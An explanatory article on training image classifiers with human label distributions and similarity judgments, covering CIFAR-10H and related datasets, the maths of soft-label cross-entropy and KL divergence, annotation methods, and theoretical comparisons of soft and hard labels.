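# Training AI on human uncertainty, soft labels and similarity judgments so that it generalizes as people do

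## What problem is training on human uncertainty meant to solve?

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as cat, dog and truck. Developers train it on labeled examples, and each label normally names one correct class. Training on human uncertainty replaces that single answer with the spread of people's answers across the classes. Related methods train the network on people's judgments of which things are alike, or adjust its internal encoding of pictures to better fit human judgments. Most of this work concerns ordinary object recognition. It aims to make networks behave better, or more like people, on inputs unlike their training examples. In principle, the same idea could extend to value judgments.

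### Many rules fit the same examples

Two learners can agree on every training example and still disagree on a new one. Suppose two learners are trained on ordinary photographs of cats and elephants, and one learns to tell the animals apart by outline while the other uses texture, such as fur or grey, wrinkled skin. Both classify every training photograph correctly, and they will keep agreeing on similar photographs, because cat outlines and cat fur occur together. But if they are shown a cat's outline filled in with elephant skin, the outline learner answers "cat" and the texture learner answers "elephant". Nothing in the training set favors either answer. Their answers depend on inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalization over others that fit the training data equally well.

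Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They started with pictures that all four of their networks had classified correctly, and made 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. They asked people to click on the category they saw. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a standard image network, chose it 22.1% of the time.

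*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many of these images do not show both cues clearly. When people named the shape and the texture in separate tasks, agreement between raters was 0.73 for shape and only 0.29 for texture, where 1 is perfect agreement. So people may have preferred shape partly because they could not make out some of the textures. The difference between people and networks is still real, since the networks relied on those same textures, but the exact percentages are uncertain.

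The rule a network learns can even depend on chance. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained ResNet-50 fifty times on the same photographs, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test photographs averaged 75.9% with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points, but on heavily pixelated versions the standard deviation was 2.4 points. They attribute this to underspecification, meaning that many different predictors do equally well on data like the training data, and training returns an arbitrary one of them.

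Pixelation is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets later. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a model that learns from photographs of dogs and is then given drawings of them. Researchers call such data out-of-distribution. An ordinary test set doesn't show how well a model will handle it, because the test examples come from the same distribution as the training data. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) notes that predictions on samples from the training distribution cannot distinguish between functions that are all near-optimal on it.

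This hurts accuracy more in some cases than in others. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) documents several shifts under which accuracy on the new data closely tracks accuracy on the old, as well as obvious counterexamples. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of real-world shifts that supplies training data from several domains, found only slightly more variation out of distribution than in distribution. The standard deviation averaged 2.6% out of distribution and 2.0% in distribution, excluding two datasets that score models on small subpopulations.

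Developers can also change a network's inductive bias on purpose. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) trained networks on images whose sharpness, contrast and color followed the development of human eyesight from birth to age 25. In a ResNet-50, the share of shape-based choices rose from 0.34 to 0.90 in the version tuned for shape. A milder version reached 0.70 and was slightly more accurate than the ordinary network (65.0% against 63.0%). Shuffling the developmental stages weakened the effect.

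### One photograph, two kinds of label

Lu and colleagues changed the pictures and left the labels alone. Training on human uncertainty does the reverse.

Suppose 100 people look at a small, blurry photograph, and 60 call it a cat and 40 a dog. The usual practice is to keep only the most common answer. This gives a hard label, which assigns cat a probability of 1 and every other class 0. It is also a majority label, because it comes from a vote. A soft label spreads probability over several classes. Here it would naturally be 0.6 for cat and 0.4 for dog, and because those numbers come from people's answers, it is also a human label distribution.

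Soft labels do not have to come from people. Label smoothing, as Valdenegro-Toro describes it, takes a fixed share of the probability, typically 0.1, and spreads it evenly over all the classes. With ten classes, the label for an image of a cat would give 0.91 to cat and 0.01 to each of the others, so truck would get as much as dog.

During training, the network's weights shift step by step so as to reduce a loss, a number that grows as predictions get worse. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy:

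H(p, q) = −Σ p(c) log q(c)

Here p is the label, q is the model's output, and the sum runs over the classes c. With a hard label, only one term is nonzero, so the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the named class. With the 60/40 soft label, the loss is the average of 100 hard-label losses, one for each person's answer.

The table compares three possible outputs for the blurry photograph, using natural logarithms.

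| Model's output | Cross-entropy, hard label | Cross-entropy, soft label | KL divergence from people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% cat, 1% dog | 0.01 | 1.85 | 1.18 |
| 60% cat, 40% dog | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 60% cat, 1% dog, 39% truck | 0.51 | 2.15 | 1.48 |

The confident model scores much better than the 60/40 model against the hard label, and it could improve only by becoming more confident. The 60/40 model scores better when the soft label is used, because 40 people said "dog" and the confident model gave that answer a probability of 1%. Those 40 people account for nearly all of the confident model's loss of 1.85.

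The bottom row matters most for generalization. This model gives "cat" the same probability as the 60/40 model does, but its second guess is a truck. With a hard label, both models get the same loss, because only the probability of "cat" counts. With the soft label, the loss is 2.15 for this model and 0.67 for the 60/40 model.

No model can get below 0.67 on this photograph. That number is the entropy of the human answers, H(p) = −Σ p(c) log p(c), which measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when everyone agrees and 0.69 for an even split between two classes. Subtracting it from the cross-entropy leaves the KL divergence:

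KL(p‖q) = Σ p(c) log [p(c) / q(c)]

KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution is from the human one, and it is zero only when the two match. Cross-entropy on soft labels is this divergence plus the entropy of the labels, which does not depend on the model. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) therefore points out that reducing cross-entropy on soft labels is the same task as reducing KL divergence from people.

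### What the extra information could rule out

For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected a dataset of human answers called CIFAR-10H. They suggest that a network that confuses a dog with a cat might be judged to generalize better than one that confuses it with a truck. In their formal argument, training aims for a low expected loss on future images, averaged over the labels those images could carry. A majority label is the best substitute for that average only if every other class has a probability of zero. When people disagree about an image, that assumption looks wrong, and the distribution of their answers should be a better estimate. Peterson and colleagues expect a better estimate to improve generalization and robustness.

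Underspecification strengthens this argument. Many functions label the blurry photograph "cat", but far fewer split it 60/40 between cat and dog while also matching people's splits on thousands of other photographs. Training on targets that also reflect which mistakes people find natural should therefore rule out some of the non-human generalizations that hard labels allow.

The effect could in principle extend to new images through the network's representation, which is its internal vector of numbers for an input. The last layer computes the scores for all classes from this vector. If training moves the vectors for ambiguous cats closer to dogs and away from trucks, the vectors for unfamiliar animals may also end up near those of similar animals. Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems represent the same things as similar, and some methods train on it directly.

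This argument is incomplete, because soft labels constrain the network on the training photographs but give it no direct information about cats with elephant skin. If blur hides fur and outline equally, a network that relies on texture can reproduce the 60/40 split as well as one that relies on outline, and the two will still disagree about the cat with elephant skin. We need experiments to find out whether training on human label distributions removes the unwanted generalizations.

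### Three goals under one name

Papers in this area often claim "better generalization" without defining "better". Peterson and colleagues, for instance, present higher accuracy on shifted data and a closer fit to human uncertainty as parts of one improvement. There are at least three separate goals, and progress on one need not bring progress on the others. The first, accuracy under shift, means choosing the correct class more often on out-of-distribution data. The second, matched uncertainty, means spreading probability over the classes as people spread their answers. The third, human-like answers, means giving the answers that people give on new inputs, including their mistakes.

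A model's uncertainty estimates can improve without a change in accuracy, even when there is no distribution shift. Singh and colleagues trained models to rate the politeness of texts, once on majority labels and once on the distribution of annotators' ratings. Accuracy was 52% both times, but the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the annotators' ratings fell from 0.43 with majority labels to 0.36 with the full distribution.

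A calibrated model does not necessarily match human uncertainty. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of its answers at 70% confidence are correct. If 100 photographs like the blurry one each have a 60/40 split in favor of cat, a model that reproduces the human distribution exactly will agree with the majority label every time, but at only 60% confidence. It will therefore appear badly underconfident on the usual measure. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) showed this on a dataset in which 100 people judged how one sentence bears on the truth of another. A hypothetical classifier that output the exact human distribution had an expected calibration error of 0.25 (zero is perfect), while an ordinary language model scored 0.14. For this reason, *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty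 in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026) uses KL divergence from people as its main measure, rather than expected calibration error, which considers only the probability of the model's top answer.

A model can also move closer to human uncertainty without changing any of its answers. Baan and colleagues applied temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a constant before they become probabilities. This changes how confident the model is but not its top choice. The calibration error fell from 0.14 to 0.03 and the average distance from the human distribution fell from 0.26 to 0.22, but the model made the same mistakes as before and its accuracy stayed at 74%.

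Models with equal accuracy can also give different answers. D'Amour and colleagues tested their ResNet-50 copies on ObjectNet, a set of photographs that show familiar objects in varied settings and configurations. The copies were almost equally accurate, at about 26%, but any two of them disagreed on 51% of the images on average, compared with 24.5% for ordinary photographs of the same classes. Some of that rise is expected, because models that are wrong more often have more ways to differ, and researchers who compare the errors of people and networks have to correct for this. Still, near-copies of one network can match in accuracy and disagree on half the images, so a gain in accuracy is weak evidence that a network has come to answer as people do.

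For object recognition, the difference may not matter much. The animal in the blurry photograph was in fact a cat or a dog, and most users would rather have the right answer than a copy of human error. Value judgments are harder, because a new moral case usually has no answer that everyone accepts and against which accuracy under shift could be measured. The nearest available check is what people would say about the case. Matching only their level of uncertainty is too weak a substitute. Suppose people split 60 to 40 in favor of calling an action acceptable, and a model splits 40 to 60. The two distributions have the same entropy, and the KL divergence is only 0.08, far below the 1.18 of the confident model in the table, yet the model favors the opposite answer. Extending the approach to values therefore requires human-like answers on cases that were absent from training. It also raises the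 awkward question of whether anyone wants a model to share people's moral mistakes.

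## How is human uncertainty collected, and what does it record?

A soft label, such as 60% cat and 40% dog, depends heavily on the question people were asked. Researchers have asked people to click on one class, type in probabilities, move sliders, or answer "yes", "no" or "unsure". These methods can give very different amounts of uncertainty, even for the same photographs.

### CIFAR-10H: one click per person

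CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 color photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. To make CIFAR-10H, Peterson and colleagues took the 10,000 photographs that researchers normally reserve for testing and recruited 2,571 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person classified 200 photographs by clicking one of ten labels around the picture. This produced 511,400 judgments, about 51 per photograph.

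In *Capturing human categorization of natural images*, Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020) first had workers practice on 60 photographs not used in the main task. Workers had to repeat any block of 20 on which they scored below 75%. During the main task, an easy-to-label picture appeared after every 20 photographs as an attention check. The team excluded the 14 people who got fewer than 75% of these checks right.

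The low resolution of the CIFAR-10 photographs was useful because people make so few mistakes on sharp photographs of distinct objects that 50 answers about one photograph would usually be identical. The team enlarged the photographs to 160 by 160 pixels, which made most of them recognizable without restoring the lost detail. People then matched the official label 95% of the time, and they most often confused dogs with cats, horses with deer, and automobiles with trucks. But much of this uncertainty comes from missing detail, so people might hesitate over quite different things in sharp photographs.

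Most of the photographs were still easy. When the team sorted all 10,000 into three bands by entropy, about 8,800 fell into the lowest band and only 200 into the highest. Everyone agreed on about 34% of the photographs, and many of the disagreements on the rest may be slips. If every click had a 2% chance of being wrong, whatever the photograph, 64% of photographs would get at least one wrong vote out of 51, close to the 66% that lacked full agreement. One stray vote is therefore weak evidence that a photograph is ambiguous.

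### Asking for more than a click

A click also doesn't record how sure the person was. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, point out that someone who is 51% sure of one class and 49% sure of another can report only the more likely one. They asked 248 people for the most probable class and its probability, an optional second class and its probability, and any classes that the image definitely did not show. If someone gave truck 70% and automobile 20%, the remaining 10% went to classes that the person had not ruled out. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10S, has about six people's answers for each of 1,000 photographs, mostly ones that the CIFAR-10H workers had disagreed about.

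Each answer took a median of 32 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds for a CIFAR-10H click. At those speeds, six people spend 192 seconds on a photograph, while 51 clicks take 92 seconds. Collins and colleagues call the extra time a significant limitation. The real difference is uncertain because the 1.8 seconds exclude practice and pauses. A CIFAR-10H session lasted 15 minutes on average, or 4.5 seconds per photograph, which would make 230 seconds for 51 people.

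*On the Informativeness of Supervision Signals* (Sucholutsky, Battleday and colleagues, 2022) added two more sets of labels for the same 10,000 photographs. For CIFAR-10DS, people moved ten sliders, one per class, to show how well each class matched the picture, with a target of about ten people per photograph. For CIFAR-10T, 1,759 people saw the correct class and rated how typical the picture was of it, giving about 35 ratings per photograph. The researchers treated the typicality rating as the probability of the correct class and divided the remaining probability equally among the other nine.

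Neither the typicality ratings behind CIFAR-10T nor the sliders behind CIFAR-10DS really measure uncertainty. An ostrich is an atypical bird, but few people would mistake it for anything else. CIFAR-10T also divides the remaining probability equally among the other classes, which amounts to label smoothing with a different strength for each image. With the sliders, someone who is sure that a picture shows an automobile may still feel that "truck" matches it fairly well. This may be why CIFAR-10DS labels give, on average, about 20% of the probability to classes other than the top one, compared with about 5% in CIFAR-10H.

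Pavlovic and colleagues showed images of handwritten digits to 480 people, who answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each possible label from 0 to 9. They didn't ask for numerical probabilities because people are poorly calibrated when they estimate them. They also rejected the usual "select all that apply" format because people tend to pick the first plausible option and stop thinking. About six people labeled each image, and the study excluded anyone who failed one of three attention checks.

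To turn these answers into probabilities, researchers must still decide how much weight to give "unsure". If someone answers "yes" to 4 and "unsure" to 9, counting both equally gives a 50/50 label, while counting "unsure" as half gives 67/33. Pavlovic and colleagues tried both. Some of their images came from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and others from a set that a neural network generated by blending pairs of digits. People agreed fully on 60% of the MNIST images but on only 19% of the generated ones. The researchers deliberately included many hard images, so the 60% does not describe MNIST as a whole.

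The table compares the methods. The costs follow from the reported pay and times, and they leave out platform fees.

| Dataset | What each person does | People per image | Approximate pay per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10H | Clicks on one class | 51 | $0.38 |
| CIFAR-10S | Gives probabilities for up to two classes and rules others out | 6 | $0.43 |
| CIFAR-10DS | Moves a slider for every class | About 10 (target) | Not reported |
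| CIFAR-10T | Rates how typical the image is of its class | 35 | Not reported |
| Re-annotated digits | Answers yes, no or unsure for every digit | 6 | £0.33 |

Wages explain part of the differences. CIFAR-10H annotators earned $1.50 for a session of about 15 minutes, or about $6 an hour, while participants in the digit study earned about £15.65 an hour.

### Doubtful people and divided crowds

Vote shares don't show how unsure each person is. If 100 people are each 60% sure that a photograph shows a cat, and all choose the class they think most likely, cat gets every vote and the label records no uncertainty. If 60 people are certain it is a cat and 40 are certain it is a dog, the vote splits 60/40, although nobody is in doubt.

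| Crowd | Label from votes | Label from averaged probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 people, each 60% sure of cat | 100% cat | 60% cat, 40% dog |
| 60 people certain of cat, 40 certain of dog | 60% cat, 40% dog | 60% cat, 40% dog |

Asking for probabilities reveals the doubt in the top row, but averaging them makes the two crowds look the same. The entropy of the average shows what has happened:

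H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(pₘ) + (1/M) Σ KL(pₘ‖p̄)

Here pₘ is the distribution that person m gives, and p̄ is the average over all M people. The entropy term on the right measures how unsure people are on average, and the KL term measures how much they differ from one another. The total is 0.67 for both crowds, but it comes entirely from personal doubt in the doubtful crowd and entirely from disagreement in the divided one. Researchers have to keep each person's answer to tell the two crowds apart.

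Real votes are harder to interpret, because people may not always click on the class they think is likelier. If people who are 60% sure of cat click on it only 60% of the time, their votes split 60/40, just as they would if 60% of people were certain of cat and 40% were certain of another class. For CIFAR-10S, Collins and colleagues asked people to consider how 100 other workers might respond, so some of the probabilities they collected may be predictions of a vote rather than personal beliefs. The entropies of the CIFAR-10S and CIFAR-10H labels had a correlation of 0.60, so the two methods agree only partly on which photographs are uncertain.

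*Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) proposes treating disagreement between people as uncertainty about the item being judged, and their low confidence as uncertainty in the measurement. The two seem hard to separate for blurry photographs, where people may lack confidence because the picture is ambiguous.

### How many answers are enough?

A 60/40 split among five people is much weaker evidence than the same split among 50. If a share p of the population would vote for cat, the share among n randomly chosen voters has a standard error of

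√(p(1 − p)/n)

The middle columns below are for a photograph that 60% of the population would call a cat and 40% a dog. The last column is for any photograph with a class that 10% of the population would choose.

| Votes | Standard error of the cat share | Chance that dog gets more votes | Chance that a class with 10% support gets none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 21.9 points | 32% | 59% |
| 10 | 15.5 points | 17% | 35% |
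| 50 | 6.9 points | 6% | 0.5% |

With five votes, the majority label differs from the population's majority almost a third of the time, and an answer held by 10% of people usually gets no votes. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, found a similar limit when workers chose which medical relation a sentence expressed. The overall distribution of answers looked different with 10 workers per sentence than with 20 or 30, and it stabilized at about 15. They expected the number of workers needed to depend on the task.

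Asking people for probabilities can reduce the number of people needed, but only when each person is unsure. If everyone is 60% sure an image shows a cat, one honest answer gives the whole distribution. But if each person is certain and they disagree, six stated probabilities contain no more information than six votes. Six people may be enough for an image whose blur affects everyone alike, but they are too few to measure how public opinion is split. In training, random errors in individual labels can partly cancel out over thousands of images. These errors matter more when researchers want to know whether a model matches people on a single image.

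### Why people disagree

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) models a label as the true answer plus an error with three parts: the difficulty of the item, stable differences between people, and each person's inconsistency between occasions. Measuring all three requires several people to label each item and some people to label the same item twice. Most of the datasets above don't include these repeat labels.

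Items can be hard to label because they are blurry or because the categories overlap. *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026) reports votes on images graded by visibility. When the reference label was "cloudy", people voted "obscured" 59% of the time and "cloudy" only 21%, despite written rules for telling them apart. The person who made the reference labels changed 54% of the exact labels when regrading 232 images three months later, though 94% of the images that got a visibility grade both times stayed within one class of their first grade. Collins and colleagues found no significant inconsistency when they repeated two photographs, but their repeats came within one short session.

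When categories are vague, clearer instructions can hide annotators' disagreement without resolving it. Aroyo and Welty describe guidelines that told annotators to assume geographic relations never change. Under that rule, a sentence about Monica Lewinsky going somewhere to get away from Washington counts as locating her in Washington. Annotators who follow the rule will agree with one another, even if they think the answer is wrong.

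Careless work can greatly affect the labels. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues collected three labels for each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs, paying a base rate of three cents for every ten labels. About 18% of the labels were wrong, compared with 5% in CIFAR-10H. The photographs come from the same collection, so the difference probably comes mainly from how the two teams recruited, trained, paid and checked their workers. A soft label made from the cheaper labels would partly reflect those working conditions.

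Annotators' backgrounds can affect their labels even when everyone is careful. In Aroyo and Welty's medical task, experts marked causal relations that they knew to be true but that the sentence did not express, while lay workers read more literally. Pavlovic and colleagues recruited people in France, Germany and the United States in case they read handwritten digits differently, but found no notable regional differences.

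Differences of opinion would remain even if everyone saw the item clearly and understood the task. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites evidence from two datasets in which people chose between language model answers. People disagreed on over 30% of the examples, and error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those disagreements.

### Noise to remove or information to keep

The older tradition in crowd labeling treats disagreement as noise. Its classic method, published by Dawid and Skene in 1979, estimates the true labels and each annotator's reliability together. It starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and uses that guess to estimate how often each annotator gives each wrong answer. It then recalculates the labels with more weight on reliable annotators, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

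The result can look like a soft label, but it estimates how likely each label is to be correct, not how many people chose it. Suppose the 100 annotators who split 60/40 between cat and dog are each right only 60% of the time, and that both animals are equally likely beforehand. Each of the 20 extra votes for cat multiplies its odds by 1.5, which brings them to about 3,300 to 1. The method therefore gives cat a probability above 99.9%, although only 60% of the annotators chose it.

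That confidence depends on the annotators making independent mistakes. If the same shadow misleads all 40 people who answered "dog", the extra votes provide much less evidence than they would if the mistakes were independent. Even with independent mistakes, the method estimates only what the camera photographed. Training a model to be unsure where people are unsure requires the human label distribution, which describes how people interpret the picture.

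Aroyo and Welty argue that disagreement is "not noise but signal", because it can reveal that a sentence is vague or that two categories overlap. *Learning from Disagreement* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021) surveys evidence that people disagree even on supposedly objective tasks, such as identifying parts of speech. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) objects to the assumption that every item has one true label, because people may differ in opinion or several answers may be plausible.

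Recording disagreement doesn't require keeping every answer. Aroyo and Welty filter out workers who consistently disagree with the crowd and do not generally agree with any other worker. They first set aside the least clear sentences, so that workers aren't penalized for being assigned them. This filter keeps a minority whose members agree with one another, but a thoughtful person with an unusual view could still look careless. CIFAR-10H avoids this problem by using obvious pictures to check attention. Such checks are harder to make for disputed moral questions, where a "wrong" answer may be a sincere opinion.

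## Why might a soft label teach a network more than a hard one?

The usual argument for soft labels comes from work in which one network labels data for another. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained a small network on the output probabilities of a large one, a technique called knowledge distillation. They argued that soft labels provide much more information per example than hard labels and a steadier training signal. For example, given a photograph of a BMW, the large network might assign "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times higher than it assigns "carrot".

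One of their experiments shows how much information such numbers can contain. They removed every 3 from the small network's training set of handwritten digits. The large network had seen 3s, and its soft labels for other digits gave some probability to "3". From those labels alone, the small network learned to recognize 87% of the 3s in the test set. That rose to 98.6% when the researchers raised its score for "3" by a constant, which they tuned on the same test set. With hard labels, the target for "3" would have been zero on every training image.

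Human votes give coarser probabilities than a teacher network does, and they give none for classes that nobody chose. So Hinton's two claims, that soft labels provide a steadier signal and more information, need checking again for human labels.

### The signal from one photograph

A classifier computes a raw score z(c) for each class and converts the scores into probabilities:

q(c) = exp z(c) / Σ exp z(j)

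Putting this into the cross-entropy H(p, q) gives −Σ p(c) z(c) + log Σ exp z(j), because the label's probabilities add up to 1. The derivative with respect to one class's score is then very simple:

∂H/∂z(c) = q(c) − p(c)

These derivatives form the gradient, and training moves the scores in the opposite direction. A class's score falls if the network gives that class more probability than the label does, and rises if it gives less.

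Suppose the network currently assigns a 70% probability to cat and 30% to dog for the blurry photograph that 60% of people call a cat and 40% call a dog. A developer could train it on the soft label, the majority label, or one randomly chosen person's vote.

| Training label | How often it occurs | Gradient for cat | Gradient for dog |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soft label | Always | 0.1 | −0.1 |
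| Sampled vote: cat | 60% of draws | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| Sampled vote: dog | 40% of draws | 0.7 | −0.7 |
| Majority label | Always | −0.3 | 0.3 |

The gradients from the sampled votes average to the soft-label gradient, since 0.6 × (−0.3) + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.1. Both methods therefore correctly lower the score for cat on average, since 70% is too high, while training on the majority label raises that score.

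Sampling adds noise, however. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, derive how much. If e is the vector with a 1 for the sampled class and 0 for the others, the average squared length of the gradient is

E‖q − e‖² = ‖q − p‖² + 1 − Σ p(c)²

For this photograph, the extra variance is 1 − Σ p(c)² = 1 − 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.48. The squared length of the soft-label gradient is only 0.02, so a single vote gives a very noisy estimate of the small correction the network needs.

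The extra variance depends only on how people voted. It is zero when they all agree and about 0.04 when one person in 51 dissents. About a third of the CIFAR-10H photographs had unanimous votes, and for those the soft and hard labels are identical, so any benefit has to come from the rest.

### Keeping the votes matters more than softening the loss

The soft-label loss is the average of the hard-label losses for the individual votes, so training on randomly sampled votes has the same expected loss as training on soft labels. A developer can therefore train on human uncertainty with an ordinary hard-label loss by drawing a new vote for each photograph on every pass through the data. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's experiments are consistent with this when all the votes are available.

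Suppose the soft label is 60% cat and 40% dog, and the network already predicts those probabilities. The soft-label gradient is zero, but the majority-label gradient is still −0.4 for cat and 0.4 for dog, so training on the majority label continues to push the network toward certainty of cat. This may partly explain why Singh and colleagues saw validation loss start to rise earlier in training with majority labels than with soft ones.

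The equivalence holds only if the developer keeps drawing new votes. If a developer draws one vote per photograph and keeps it, each photograph has a hard label, and some of those labels name the less popular class. Over a very large dataset these errors average out. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes finite datasets. In its model, the probability of a label depends on a weighted sum of d input numbers, of which only s matter, and there are more examples (n) than inputs. Training on the true probabilities recovers the weights exactly, but the weights that best fit one sampled label per example are wrong.

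The size of the error from training on hard labels depends on the learner's inductive bias. Ordinary gradient descent in this model treats all directions in the input space alike, and its excess loss is at least of order (d − 1)/n. A variant that favors solutions with few nonzero weights reduces the excess loss to order (s log d)/n. With 1,000 inputs (d), five of which matter (s), and 10,000 examples (n), these come to about 0.1 and 0.003, ignoring constant factors. So a suitable inductive bias can make up for much of the information lost in hard labels.

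### Does a steadier signal make a better network?

Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026), in *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, argue that soft labels mainly make training faster. They compared a simple model trained on ordinary labels with the same model trained on the probabilities produced by a teacher model, and proved that both end up with the same weights. Training on soft labels reaches those weights with less random variation, and this benefit grows with the variance of the labels.

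This result seems to contradict Ghosh and colleagues' because the soft labels come from different sources. When the dataset is finite, the teacher in Xie and colleagues' model learns from the same hard labels as the student, so its soft labels add no evidence. Ghosh and colleagues assume soft labels that give the true probabilities. Fifty human votes are closer to this assumption, because they include 49 votes that a single label would leave out.

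In *How many labelers do you have?*, Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022) modeled m people voting independently on each of many two-class examples, with a linear classifier trained on either all the votes or only the majority label. If the classifier's assumptions about how people vote are correct, the variance of its decision boundary shrinks like 1/m with all the votes and like 1/√m with the majority label. With 50 votes per example, those factors are 1/50 and about 1/7, ignoring constants. The majority-trained classifier is also overconfident, with scores too large by a factor that grows like √m.

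Yet with enough examples, the majority label in this model still leads to the correct boundary. A different objective can distort the probabilities without changing the answers. The comparison reverses if the classifier's assumptions about voting are wrong, for example if it treats all annotators alike when some are more reliable than others. More votes per example then no longer reduce the variance of the all-votes method, while the majority method keeps its 1/√m improvement. This is an argument for majority labels when nobody can model the annotators well.

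Soft labels may also help small networks. Mandal, Lin and Srikant (2024), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Soft-Label vs Hard-Label Training in Neural Networks*, trained networks to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. A network with four hidden neurons reached 95.6% accuracy when trained on soft labels from a 512-neuron teacher, and 88.8% when trained on hard labels. With eight neurons, the gap was under one percentage point. They argue that soft labels require only small changes to the weights, so the network keeps the useful features it happened to start with, whereas hard labels move the weights further from their starting values.

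They also prove how many neurons are enough to bring the training error below ε. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number grows like 1/(γ²ε) for soft labels and 1/γ⁴ for hard ones, where γ measures how cleanly the two classes separate. If γ and ε are both 0.1, these expressions equal 1,000 and 10,000. But the proof only shows that this many neurons are enough, so a hard-label network might need fewer. The soft labels in the proof also come from an idealized, infinitely wide version of the same kind of network, so a wide enough network can match them, but nobody has shown this for human votes.

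All of this assumes good soft labels. *Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes* (2025) derives an error bound that depends on how far the soft labels are from the true label distribution. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) reviews a related result that the best teacher is the one whose probabilities are closest to the true ones, even if another teacher is more accurate. Averaging over more people makes a label steadier but doesn't remove bias, so it won't fix slider ratings if they record resemblance instead of doubt.

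### Counting labels as comparisons

Sucholutsky and colleagues tried to measure the extra information in a soft label by translating labels into comparisons of the form "x is closer to y than to z". They treat each image as a point in a representation, and each class as a point at the center of its members. A hard label "cat" means that the image is closer to the cat center than to any other center, and that the cat center is closer to this image than to any image with a different label.

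A soft label ranks all the classes for an image. If it gives cat 60%, dog 30% and deer 10%, the image is closest to cat, then dog, then deer. Soft labels also rank the images for each class, since an image labeled 60% cat should be closer to the cat center than one labeled 20% cat. The counts below assume that the hard labels divide the images evenly among the classes.

| Comparisons | Hard labels | Soft labels |
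| --- | --- | --- |
| Between classes, for each image | n(k − 1) | nk(k − 1)/2 |
| Between images, for each class | n²(1 − 1/k) | kn(n − 1)/2 |
| Total | n(k − 1) + n²(1 − 1/k) | kn(k + n − 2)/2 |
| Total for n = k = 10 | 180 | 900 |

With n + k points there are 3·C(n + k, 3) possible comparisons, three for each set of three points. For ten images and ten classes that makes 3,420, of which hard labels determine 5% and soft labels 26%.

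Sucholutsky and colleagues distinguish three cases, with many images per class, one, or fewer than one. The last is possible because a soft label gives some information about classes that have no image of their own. The percentages below follow from their formulas.

| Situation | Images | Classes | Answered by hard labels | Answered by soft labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Many examples | 1,000 | 10 | 0.18% | 0.98% |
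| One-shot | 10 | 10 | 5.3% | 26% |
| One-shot, larger | 100 | 100 | 0.50% | 25% |
| Fewer than one-shot | 10 | 100 | 0.17% | 8.3% |

With many examples, both shares shrink in proportion to 1/n. In the one-shot case, the soft-label share levels off at a quarter as the dataset grows, while the hard-label share goes to zero. With fewer images than classes, both shares fall as classes are added, but the hard-label share falls much faster.

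They conclude that soft labels become more attractive as classes increase or labels become scarce. The formulas support the claim about classes better than the one about scarcity. With k classes, soft labels give about k/2 times as many comparisons as hard labels, almost regardless of the number of images. For ten classes, the ratio is 5 with ten images and 5.5 with a thousand. If soft labels help more on small datasets, the more likely reason is that each additional comparison is more useful when there are few.

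To check the theory, they simulated points in 5 to 125 dimensions, computed labels from the points' distances to the class centers, and tried to recover the original similarities from the comparisons. Recovery was better where the formulas gave a higher share. But the theory already assumes that labels depend on these distances, so the simulations don't test whether people's votes reflect them.

### How much of the count is real information?

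Many of the comparisons are redundant. If an image is closer to cat than to dog, and closer to dog than to deer, it must be closer to cat than to deer. A soft label over ten classes gives 45 comparisons for one image, but they all follow from a single ranking of the classes. There are 10! possible rankings, so the comparisons contain at most about 22 bits of information. A hard label's nine comparisons follow from one choice among ten classes, or 3.3 bits. By this measure, the soft label still contains more information after accounting for redundancy.

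Real votes don't rank all ten classes, though. If 60 of 100 people say cat and 40 say dog, the other eight classes tie, which leaves 17 comparisons: cat over dog, and each of those two over the remaining eight. A unanimous vote gives nine, the same as a hard label. Hinton and colleagues found that for easy digits, much of the information was in the ratios of very small probabilities, such as one in a million against one in a billion. A panel of 51 people can't capture those ratios, because the smallest probability above zero it can record is about 2%.

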